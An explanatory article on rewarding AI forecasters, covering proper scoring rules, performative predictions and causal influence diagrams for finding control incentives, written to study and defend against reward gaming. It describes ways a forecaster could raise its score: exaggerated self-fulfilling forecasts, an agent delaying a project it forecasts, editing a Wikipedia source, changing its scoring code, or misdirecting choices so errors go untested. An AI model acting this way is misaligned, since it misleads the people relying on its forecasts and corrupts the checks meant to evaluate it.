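# Which events are safe to reward an AI for predicting correctly

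## What does it mean to reward a forecast?

An AI forecaster is a system that gives probabilities for events whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as whether it will rain on Saturday, whether a bank will fail this year, or whether two governments will sign a treaty by June. Developers train and compare these systems by waiting for the outcome and giving better scores to the forecasts that came closer. A system can improve its score by understanding the world better, but for some events it can also do so by changing the outcome or how the outcome is recorded. Identifying the events for which only the first way works is a problem in AI safety. Most of the tools for working on it come from statistics, where methods for scoring weather forecasts date to the mid-twentieth century.

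### From question to score

The principal (the person or organisation that asks for the forecast and sets the reward) writes a question with a deadline and a named data source. The principal might ask "Will the gauge at the city weather station record at least one millimetre of rain on Saturday?" rather than "Will the weekend be wet?", which is too vague. The forecaster answers with a probability, say 70%. On Sunday somebody looks up the gauge reading and records a yes or a no, which forecasters call resolution. A formula then converts the probability and the outcome into a score. A human forecaster's bonus may depend on this score. If the forecaster is an AI in training, the training process uses the score to adjust the model's internal parameters, making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

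The formula needs some care, because some formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose the principal pays one penny for each percentage point that the forecaster put on whatever happened, so that a 70% forecast of rain earns 70 pence if it rains and 30 pence if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it expects 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 pence. The same forecaster would expect 70 pence by announcing 100%.

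### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, provided that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the usual definition. Write *q* for what the forecaster believes, *p* for what it states, and S(*p*, *q*) for the score it then expects. The rule is proper if S(*q*, *q*) ≥ S(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*, and strictly proper if honesty does strictly better than every other report. (Talk of an AI's "beliefs" is itself an assumption, which they make openly.)

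Two strictly proper rules are widely used. The Brier score, introduced in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, (*p* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. It is a penalty, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, and higher is better. The table shows what each rule yields for a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%.

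| Stated chance of rain | Brier if rain | Brier if dry | Expected Brier | Log if rain | Log if dry | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** | −0.36 | −1.20 | **−0.61** |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

Shading the forecast in either direction raises the expected penalty under both rules. They differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. A forecaster who states a 100% chance of rain and then sees a dry Saturday receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. The expected Brier penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so an honest forecast minimizes the expected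 penalty. The second term, 0.21 in the example, comes from the uncertainty of the weather.

There are infinitely many other proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2007 that each strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex function, which for a yes-or-no question is a curve that bends upward like a bowl. The curve's height at *q* is the expected score of a forecaster who believes *q* and reports it honestly. If the forecaster states a different probability *p*, the expected score is the height at *q* of the line tangent to the curve at *p*. This is lower because the curve lies above each tangent line except where they touch. Oesterheld and colleagues use a quadratic score that, for a yes-or-no question, equals one minus twice the Brier penalty, and its curve is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². At 70%, the curve's height is 0.58 and the height of the tangent drawn at 90% is 0.50, which is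 the score the exaggerating forecaster in the table would expect under this rule.

The negative of the logarithmic rule is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models to predict text. A strictly proper rule therefore scores these models' predictions from the start of training, before anyone asks them to forecast events such as elections.

### The assumption behind the result

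All of this arithmetic holds *q* fixed while *p* varies. The chance of rain on Saturday is 70% whether the forecaster says 50%, 70% or 90%, and the proof that an honest forecast scores best depends on this. The proof therefore needs an exogenous event, meaning one that nothing the forecaster says or does can make more or less likely. Rain comes close. If the event is manipulable, the forecaster can change *q* as well, and with it the leftover term in the algebra. A forecaster that could turn a 70% chance of rain into a certainty could cut its best expected Brier penalty from 0.21 to zero.

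The assumption can fail when people read a forecast and their reactions change the event, which cannot happen with rain. Researchers call such a forecast a performative prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Rubi and Johannes, in an essay on question-answering AIs for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describe two prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a research partner or a romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either may influence who contacts them.

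It can also fail because the forecaster does something else that changes the event. A forecaster with an aeroplane and silver iodide might produce some rain from a suitable cloud. More plausibly, an AI agent could forecast that a software project will miss its Friday deadline and then, if it can edit the project's code, cause the delay itself. This can work even if nobody reads the forecast. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who makes the general point about people that to be certain where someone will be tomorrow, you have to put them there.

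Finally, something may change the record of an event without changing the event. If someone pours water into the gauge on a dry day, the gauge records a millimetre of rain, and the formula calculates the reward from that reading. The person pouring need not be the forecaster. People with money at stake already argue over how outcomes are recorded. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists the gaming of resolution criteria among the persistent nuisances of prediction markets, where traders bet on the answers to such questions. Automated contests are similarly vulnerable. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, generates some of its questions from economic databases and stock prices, and others from Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit.

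### Why people want forecasting AIs

One reason to want an AI that only forecasts is that it seems safer than one that acts. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the idea in 2012 under the name oracle AI, and Oesterheld and colleagues cite their paper as a source of the design. An oracle only answers questions. People decide what to do with its predictions, and it pursues no goals of its own in the world. This restriction seems to deal with the aeroplane and the watering can, since an oracle cannot use either. It does not prevent the bank run, because the prediction alone can cause it. For that reason, much of the worry about rewarding forecasts has come from the oracle proposal.

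Scoring forecasts also appeals to developers because the score depends on what happens rather than on a judge's opinion. Judging an AI's essay on Russian politics takes an expert, who may simply prefer fluent writing. Harford notes that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and that asking them questions nobody can answer yet is a way to test them despite this.

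Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters, the unusually accurate amateurs identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions. An AI forecaster can be asked any question at any time. The usual system, as Alexander describes it, is a frontier model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process with prompts, search tools and helper agents. Such a system is already more than an oracle, because it uses tools before it answers. Some of these systems also trade, and one founder told Alexander that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market.

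### How good they are

At the end of 2026, AI forecasters are roughly level with the best humans on the kind of question that contests ask. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with new topical questions each week. The autumn edition, which opened in August, offered $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026). On 20 August, while the summer contest was still running, a bot was already in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

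Finishing first in one season is partly luck. Metaculus runs a steadier comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Only the best bots came this close, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

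ForecastBench results are similar, though the scale is different: 100 means being certain about everything and never wrong, and 50 means answering 50% to every question. Harford gives October scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning. The comparison is weaker than the decimals make it look. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, says in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since used a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time.

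Both human and machine forecasters are still far from the top of that scale. Harford explains that someone would score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to each of a list of events that all then happened, which works out to a Brier penalty of about 0.097 per question. Scores could therefore rise a lot, though better forecasting may not be able to produce all of that gain. The questions are seldom about events like the weather, which forecasts don't affect. The spring 2026 round of the Metaculus comparison asked how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Both outcomes depend on people who can read a forecast, and who are more likely to read it and act on it as the forecaster's record improves.

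### Incentive and behaviour

A scoring arrangement gives a forecaster an incentive to interfere if interfering would raise the forecaster's score. We can check this with pencil and paper, but we can't tell from it whether a particular forecaster will interfere. A meteorologist who gets a bonus based on her Brier score and walks past the rain gauge every morning has an incentive to pour water into it, but very few meteorologists would. An AI model may also leave an incentive unexploited, perhaps because nothing it tried in training ever affected an outcome, so interfering never earned it a higher score.

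During training, scores change the model. Once it is deployed, its parameters usually stay fixed, and many of its forecasts are never scored. A deployed model therefore acts on the habits it learned in training, even when its forecasts no longer earn a reward.

Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data. Its forecasts in training cannot affect the outcomes, which are already in the past. The oracle could learn to predict the world as it will actually go, including people's reactions to the forecast, or as it would have gone had the oracle made no forecast. Both habits give the same answers in training, so they earn the same score. On a live question about a bank, where people can react to the forecast, the two habits give different answers. If several forecasts would each come true once published, an oracle with the first habit might even choose the one that leaves the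 least uncertainty. Rubi and Johannes think that a model blind to every effect of its own forecasts would be safest. They also say that nobody knows how to arrange training to make such a model likelier, and they think it is unlikely to arise by default. That last view is a judgement about how models generalise, and others may disagree. There is a firmer argument that the principal cannot tell from the model's score on settled questions which habit it learned, however accurate it was.

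## Why does rewarding accuracy reward making the world more predictable?

The rain example generalizes to other events and to scoring rules other than the Brier score. Under every strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster expects a higher score in at least one of the two certain cases, where the event is sure to happen or sure not to, than when the outcome is in doubt. A forecaster that can influence the event can therefore gain by making it more predictable.

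### Where the incentive comes from

The incentive comes from the shape of the curve that plots an honest forecaster's expected score against the event's true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call this curve G in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, and it is bowl-shaped. A forecaster that reports 70% on every question receives one score if the event happens and another if it does not. Its expected score is the average of the two, weighted by the true probability, so its graph is a straight line. Every other fixed report has its own straight line. Under a proper rule, an honest report earns the highest expected score at each probability, so G follows the topmost line and can bend upward but never downward.

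A straight line joining the two ends of G, at 0% and 100%, lies above the curve everywhere in between, so at least one end is higher than any given point between them. Whatever the event's current probability, an honest forecaster would therefore score higher on average if the event were certain to happen, if it were certain not to happen, or in either case. Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, the two ends are equally high, so certainty in either direction raises the expected score.

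An asymmetric scoring rule can reward changing an event's probability in only one direction. Gneiting and Raftery show that any bounded, strictly convex function produces a strictly proper rule, so a principal who fears that the forecaster might prevent an event could choose the curve *q*², which is lowest at 0%. Making the event less likely would then always lower the forecaster's expected score, though making it more likely would still raise it.

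The same bend in the curve also rewards a forecaster for finding things out. Suppose that research on a 60% event will move the forecaster's belief to either 90% or 15%. For its current belief to be 60%, it must expect to reach 90% six times in ten and 15% four times in ten. Under the quadratic rule, whose curve is *q*² + (1 − *q*)², the honest scores at those beliefs are 0.82 and 0.745, which average 0.79 when weighted by those chances. Without the research, the forecaster would expect 0.52. If the curve were a straight line, research would not change the expected score. The principal could remove the reward for interference only by making the curve completely flat, which would also remove the reward for research.

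Gneiting and Raftery warn of a related problem in meteorology, where scores from different places or seasons mix the forecaster's ability with how predictable the weather was. The usual remedy is a skill score, which measures the forecaster against a reference such as the historical frequency of rain on that date. This does not remove the incentive to interfere. The expected score of a fixed reference forecast is a straight line as a function of the true probability, and subtracting a straight line from G changes its slope but not its curvature. If the reference and the true probability are both 60%, an honest forecaster does no better than the reference on average. If it forces the event's probability to 99%, it beats the reference by 0.30 on average, and if it forces the probability to 1%, by 0.70.

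### When interference pays

Return to the plain quadratic rule and the event at 60%. The honest forecaster expects 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it can force the event to 99%, and reports 99%, it expects 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.98. Interfering raises its expected reward whenever

stakes × (G after − G before) > cost of interfering.

If the principal pays £1,000 per unit of score, the left side is about £460. The right side includes effort, the risk of a penalty and any other reward that the forecaster gives up. An AI agent that can delay a software project by leaving one bug unfixed gives up much less than £460. For a forecaster that has to hire an aeroplane and seed a cloud, the right side may well be more than £460. When the forecaster is an AI in training, no money changes hands, and both sides are amounts of reward.

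The gain is largest for the most uncertain events. Raising an event's probability to 99% gains 0.48 if it starts at 50%, 0.30 if it starts at 80% and 0.08 if it starts at 95%. Unfortunately, forecasts are also most useful to a principal when the event is uncertain.

Because G curves upward, interference also has increasing returns. Moving the event from 60% to 70% adds 0.06 to the expected score, and the next three steps of ten points add 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18. Suppose the forecaster has to give up 0.10 for each step. Taking only the first step leaves it 0.04 worse off, but going all the way to certainty gains 0.48 and gives up 0.40, which leaves it 0.08 better off. So a principal who sees that small interventions don't benefit the forecaster can't conclude that large ones don't. The incentive also grows with the number of questions, since a forecaster with twenty questions that all depend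 on one decision gets the gain twenty times from a single act.

A forecaster can also make its task easier by steering people towards an event that is already predictable. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a highway where traffic jams are hard to predict. The forecaster falsely predicts a terrible jam there, which sends drivers to another route whose traffic it can predict well.

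In their numerical version, adapted from work by Othman and Sandholm, a decision-maker picks whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the decision-maker takes the 50% option and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely puts that option at 20%, the decision-maker takes the other one, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

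### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In these examples, the forecaster acts on the world or misdirects a choice. In the previous section's bank run, the forecast itself changes the event. The statisticians who built the theory of scoring rules knew it left this out. Boeken and colleagues point to a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event.

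Economists have long debated whether a forecast can be accurate when publishing it affects the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be right. The term "performative prediction" comes from a 2020 machine learning paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt on models that change the data they are later judged against.

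Oesterheld and colleagues combine this idea with scoring rules. If the forecaster announces *p*, the event has probability *f*(*p*) once people have heard the forecast. A forecast is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*. They treat fixed points as the standard of honesty, because a forecaster that knows how people will react and reports a fixed point is stating what it believes. The performatively optimal report is the one with the highest expected score when *f*(*p*) is the true probability. The question is whether this report is also honest, meaning a fixed point.

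An honest report does not always exist. If *f* is continuous, there is at least one fixed point, and if its slope is always between −1 and 1, there is exactly one. If *f* jumps, there may be none. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak exceeds 50%. In their stylised version, distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without distancing the outbreak always happens. Any forecast above 50% makes the outbreak impossible and any other forecast makes it certain, so no forecast can be right.

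The bank run has the opposite trouble. Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for how the newspaper's readers react:

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The last term is zero when *p* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three are fixed points. The table applies the quadratic rule to several possible forecasts.

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run once published | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
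| 0% | 8.1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | **0.89** |

A forecaster gets the most reward by reporting that a run is certain. That forecast is inaccurate, because it makes the chance of a run 94.6%, the highest that any forecast could cause. A forecast of 10% would have been accurate, and the bank would probably have survived.

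### Why the best-paid report is rarely honest

The bank run is unusual in having three honest forecasts. A dishonest forecast can also score best when there is only one honest forecast and the forecaster has little influence. Suppose *f* is a straight line with slope 0.2 and a fixed point at 80%, so that raising the forecast by ten points raises the event's probability by two. The honest forecast is 80%, which scores 0.68. The highest-scoring forecast is 90%, which scores 0.692 even though it raises the event's probability only to 82% and is therefore eight points too high.

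The Brier penalty is the sum of the forecast's squared error and the event's own uncertainty, so a forecaster can lower it by making the event easier to predict, even if the forecast becomes less accurate. Moving the forecast from 80% to 90% adds 0.0064 of squared error but removes 0.0124 of uncertainty, which lowers the penalty by 0.006.

The gain from exaggerating is especially large relative to the loss when the exaggeration is small. If the forecaster says 81%, the event's probability moves to 80.2%. The squared error is 0.000064, while the uncertainty falls by 0.0012, about nineteen times as much. The error term is at its minimum at the honest report, so a slight movement in either direction barely increases it. The uncertainty term is usually not at its minimum there, so it changes in proportion to the movement. With two outcomes, an honest report strictly between 0% and 100% can earn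 the highest reward only if *f* or G is flat at that point. Where *f* is flat, slight changes in the forecast have no effect on the event. Under the quadratic rule, G is flat only at 50%.

The distortion grows quickly with influence. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) derives a formula for the report with the highest expected score under the quadratic rule when the event drifts towards the forecast. Chan's model also allows for audits that penalise misreporting, but the figures here set that penalty to zero. For a fixed point of 80%, a slope of 0.1 makes the highest-scoring report about 84%. At a slope of 0.29, it reaches 100%, although the event then has a probability of only 86%.

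A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. Chan models an election in which a forecast of near-certain victory persuades the favourite's supporters to stay at home, making the result closer. The highest-scoring forecast then understates the favourite's chances instead of overstating them, because an extreme forecast would make the election harder to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can favor a dishonest report in this way. For any fixed point that gives each outcome some chance, they construct a function *f* whose only fixed point is that one, but under which a different report scores higher. This happens even though, in their construction, the event's probability always changes less than the forecast does. They also show that if a smooth *f* is drawn at random, under mild conditions on the draw, the probability that the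 highest-scoring report is honest is zero, leaving aside reports that rule out some outcome.

That theorem describes what the reward favours when the forecaster knows *f* and can work out the best report. A trained model may never find that report. In the 80% example, the extra reward is 0.012 per question, which a learning process could easily miss among the much larger variation from individual outcomes, though it might detect the difference over very many questions. Some learning procedures also settle on fixed points, because they never give the model credit for changing the event's probability.

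### How inaccurate the best-paid report can be

It would matter little that reports are almost never honest if the errors were tiny. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the error can't exceed a limit set by the forecaster's influence and the shape of the scoring rule. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the limit is the steepest slope of *f* multiplied by the distance between the report and 50%. In the example above, the limit is 0.2 × 40, or eight points, which equals the actual error. If the forecaster has no influence, the limit is zero and the ordinary theory applies.

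The logarithmic rule limits the error to about 22 points times the slope, compared with 50 points times the slope for the quadratic rule. In the same example, with a slope of 0.2 and a fixed point of 80%, the highest-scoring report under the logarithmic rule is about 85.5%, and the event then has a probability of about 81%. This error is roughly half as large as under the quadratic rule. Because the logarithmic rule's penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite, the forecaster can never gain by claiming certainty unless the claim makes the event certain.

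Large errors require the forecast to have a lot of influence on the event, but they can occur even when the fixed point is close to 50%. Suppose an event has a fixed point of 51% and a slope of 0.5. Under the quadratic rule, the report with the highest expected reward is 100%, which raises the event's probability only to 75.5%. The forecaster therefore tells the principal that the event is certain, when it has about a one in four chance of not happening. The forecaster expects to gain only 0.01 more from this report than from reporting 51%, so a weak incentive can favour a very inaccurate report.

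When an event has two possible outcomes, a principal can in theory choose a better rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the principal knows a limit on the forecaster's influence, it can design a strictly proper rule that keeps the error of the highest-scoring report as small as it likes. Their proof uses a curve that grows exponentially, which makes the penalty for any error large compared with the gain from moving the event.

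The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. Suppose the influence is 0.2 and the principal will accept an error of one percentage point. Under an exponential rule of the required steepness, a slight misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score about 28 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. If the principal will accept an error of only a tenth of a point, the ratio is about 300 trillion. An AI trained on such a rule would learn a great deal about events with probabilities near two thirds and almost nothing about events with probabilities near one half. Another of their theorems shows that under every rule with the same guarantee, this unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

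Uneven stakes don't help when there are three or more outcomes. If the principal asks which of three parties will win an election, each forecast is a point inside a triangle and G is a bowl above it. The exponential trick makes the bowl curve sharply in the uphill direction, but a forecaster can also misreport sideways, along a contour. Because the contours have to fit around the triangle, some stretch of them must be fairly straight, and misreporting along that stretch carries only a small penalty. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an *f* under which this sideways misreport moves the true probabilities uphill, where the forecaster's score is higher. The resulting error shrinks only in proportion to the forecaster's influence, whatever strictly proper rule the principal picks.

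This result shows that the principal can't remove the error by choosing a rule, but not that the remaining error has to be large. When the influence is slight, the proof guarantees an error of only about 0.013 times the influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with five outcomes and the quadratic rule to see what errors are typical. They generated 1,000 random linear functions *f* and computed the highest-scoring report for each, abandoning 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948 cases, the average inaccuracy was 0.100 and the average distance from the report to the fixed point was 0.152. Both are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. An inaccuracy of 0.100 could mean that the forecaster overstated one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understated another's by seven. The inaccuracy was below 0.042 in a quarter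 of the cases and above 0.138 in another quarter.

The strength of the forecaster's influence explained only part of this variation. Inaccuracy had a correlation of about 0.31 with influence and 0.41 with how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal chances. So a forecast can be quite inaccurate even when its audience reacts only mildly, if some outcomes are already more likely than others.

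The simulations are a poor guide to any particular real question because a randomly drawn *f* gives the forecaster considerable influence over all five outcomes. A forecast of an asteroid's orbit has no influence, and most election forecasts probably have a little. Nobody has measured *f* for a representative set of forecasting questions. The simulations still show that the errors in the worked examples don't occur only with carefully chosen numbers.

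### When several forecasts would be honest

Suppose the principal solves the accuracy problem, and the forecaster reports only fixed points. In the bank-run example, it may report 10%, 60% or 90%. All three are honest, and the principal could rely on any of them when deciding what to do. But by choosing one, the forecaster in effect decides how likely the run will be.

These answers still get different scores. An honest forecast scores G at the fixed point, so 60% scores 0.52 while 10% and 90% both score 0.82. The rule therefore rewards moving away from the uncertain answer, but the score is the same whether the bank probably survives or probably fails, and it doesn't depend on how much harm is done to depositors. If the upper fixed point were 91% instead of 90%, honestly forecasting a probable run would score higher than honestly forecasting probable calm, 0.84 against 0.82.

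Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this holds for every strictly proper rule. A fixed point that lies between other fixed points never scores highest, because a convex curve can't be highest in the middle. With two outcomes, the highest-scoring fixed point is always the one with the lowest or the highest probability. The exponential rule that nearly guarantees honesty has a curve that rises all the way, so it always gives the highest score to the fixed point with the highest probability. For the bank, that means a 90% chance of a run. A principal could reverse the rule to reward the lowest fixed point instead, but would first have to know which answer to each question was harmful.

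They suggest limiting the use of a forecaster that reports fixed points to questions with a single, acceptable fixed point. If changing the forecast always changes the outcome by a smaller amount, there is only one fixed point, so the forecaster has no choice among fixed points, but that fixed point can still be bad. The principal also has to know roughly how people will react to the forecast before asking the question.

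Checking the forecaster's record against outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. A record is called calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for every other percentage. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react to them, even if their reaction changes abruptly, as in the Covid example. In that example, the forecaster can choose randomly between a forecast just below 50% and one just above it. The outbreak then happens about half the time, so the forecasts pass any calibration test too coarse to distinguish the two numbers.

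Perdomo also proves that calibrated forecasts can be as uninformative as possible. In an extreme case, an event's probability always becomes whatever the forecaster announces. A forecaster that always says 50% is then perfectly calibrated but scores 0.5, the lowest score an honest forecaster can get under the quadratic rule. One that always says 100% is equally calibrated and scores 1. Perdomo considers this a weakness of aiming for calibration, because people make predictions about health or poverty in order to change outcomes, and a forecaster that steers outcomes may do better. A principal who wants information without steering has the opposite worry, that the forecaster can double its score by announcing 100% instead of 50% and still have a flawless record of forecasts and outcomes.

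## How can one test whether a forecaster gains by influencing an event?

The calculations so far used the function *f*, which gives an event's probability once people have heard the forecast. A principal rarely knows *f*, but often knows whether a forecast can affect the event at all. For example, a forecast can change a share price because traders react to it, but it can't change whether it rains. The principal can use this knowledge to draw a causal influence diagram and work out whether a forecaster could gain by influencing the event.

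### How to read a diagram

The diagram consists of nodes connected by arrows. A decision node stands for something the forecaster chooses, such as the probability it reports. A chance node stands for something it doesn't choose directly, such as the weather. A utility node stands for the reward, which here is the score.

An arrow from A to B means that A can directly affect B. If somebody changed A, B might change too, but nothing before A would. An arrow from A into a decision node means that the forecaster knows A when it decides. Arrows can't form a loop. A chain of arrows that all point the same way is called a directed path.

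Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect, while a drawn arrow allows an effect of any size, including zero.

The diagram for a forecast of rain on Saturday has these arrows:

- Thursday's weather → satellite images → forecast
- Thursday's weather → Saturday's rain
- forecast → score
- Saturday's rain → score

It rains more often after a 90% forecast than after a 10% forecast because both the forecast and the rain depend on Thursday's weather. The forecast does not affect the rain, so forcing the forecaster to report 90% whatever the images showed would not make rain on Saturday more likely.

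A forecast that a share will close above £10 on Friday needs a similar diagram with one more route:

- company news → forecast
- company news → share price
- forecast → traders' orders → share price
- forecast → score
- share price → score

Decision analysts originally used influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine learning system will do if it maximises a given reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the same method to getting an AI to reveal what it knows.

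### Being able to gain from control, and having it

A rain forecaster would score higher if it could switch the rain on and off. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) call this an intervention incentive in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. A decision-maker has an intervention incentive over a variable if being free to set that variable would raise its best expected reward. To find these incentives, they delete any arrows in the causal diagram that bring the decision-maker useless information, then look for a directed path from the variable to the reward, such as the one from Saturday's rain to the forecaster's score.

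An intervention incentive is a poor guide to behaviour because it ignores what the decision-maker can do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) notes that a chess program always has an intervention incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot cause it.

The 2021 paper therefore defines an instrumental control incentive, which covers only influence the decision-maker has. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition in an Alignment Forum post by imagining two copies of the decision. The first copy affects the world only through a variable *X*, and the second affects it in every other way. The decision-maker has an instrumental control incentive over *X* if changing the first copy changes the expected reward.

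In symbols, let *U* be the reward. Let *U*(*X* under *d*) be the reward if everything happened as usual except that *X* took the value it would have had under a different decision *d*. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some *d* for which

E[*U*(*X* under *d*) | what the forecaster knows] ≠ E[*U* | what the forecaster knows].

In the previous section's example with a fixed point of 80%, the highest-scoring report was 90%, which raised the event's probability to 82% and had an expected score of 0.692. If the formula still scores the 90% report but the public hears 80%, the event's probability stays at 80% and the expected score falls to 0.66. Part of the forecaster's score therefore came from the public's reaction, so the forecaster has an instrumental control incentive over the event. If the event is rain, the expected score is the same whichever number the public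 hears.

### What a path proves

Everitt and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive over *X* if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through *X* to the reward. In the rain diagram, the only path from the forecast goes straight to the score, so the forecaster can have no such incentive to control the rain. In the share-price diagram, a path runs from the forecast through the traders' orders and the share price to the score, so the forecaster may have an incentive to control both.

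A missing path rules out the incentive. If no path leads from the decision to *X*, *X* takes the same value whatever the forecaster decides. If no path leads from *X* to the reward, changing *X* doesn't change the reward. Either way, the two expected rewards in the definition are equal. This holds for every scoring rule, any stakes and any probabilities that fit the diagram, so the principal doesn't need to know *f*.

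A path proves only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create the incentive. Carey (2024) constructs such a set in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. The decision is 0 or 1, each node on the path copies the one before it, and every other node is fixed at 0. The reward is the copy at the end of the path, so the best decision is 1, which earns a reward of 1. If *X* instead took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the later nodes would copy that 0 and the reward would be 0.

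With some other numbers, the same path creates no incentive. Suppose the fixed point in the forecasting example is 50% instead of 80%. The highest-scoring report under the quadratic rule is then 50%, which scores 0.5 whether or not the event happens. The forecast can still influence the event, but that influence would not change the report's score.

Such exceptions are probably rare. If the fixed point is 51%, the highest-scoring report is about 51.3%, so there is again a tiny incentive. Meek proved in 1995 that when a causal graph allows two variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent for almost all numerical values consistent with the graph. Everitt and colleagues thought in 2019 that this result could probably be adapted to incentives, but Carey still listed this as an open question in 2024.

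### The arrows that must be missing

In the two forecasting diagrams, the forecaster only reports a probability, and the event itself determines the score. In practice, an AI agent also searches, runs code and sends messages, and the scoring formula uses a record of the event. A fuller diagram therefore adds a second decision node for these other actions and replaces the arrow from the event to the score with event → record → score.

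The table lists the routes that would let the forecaster raise its score without forecasting better.

| Starts at | Leads to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Event | Depositors read that a bank run is likely and withdraw their money |
| Forecast | Record | An official who has read a confident forecast settles a borderline case to match it |
| Forecast | Which forecasts get a score | A low forecast persuades the principal to drop an option, so nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded |
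| Other actions | Event | An agent delays the software project whose deadline it is forecasting |
| Other actions | Record | An agent edits the Wikipedia page that the question uses as its source |
| Other actions | Scoring program | An agent changes the code that calculates its score |

The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision, but Carey shows how to apply it to diagrams with several. The principal tests each decision in turn, treating the others as chance nodes. If no decision has a path through *X* to the reward, the forecaster has no instrumental control incentive over *X*, whatever policy it follows at its other decisions.

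Formally, an event is exogenous if no directed path leads to it from any of the forecaster's decisions, whether through people, machines or anything else. Rewarding predictions of an exogenous event can still be unsafe. A forecaster that can't affect Saturday's rain may still be able to affect the rain gauge, so the record needs the same test. Any path to the event also leads to the record, because the event affects the record.

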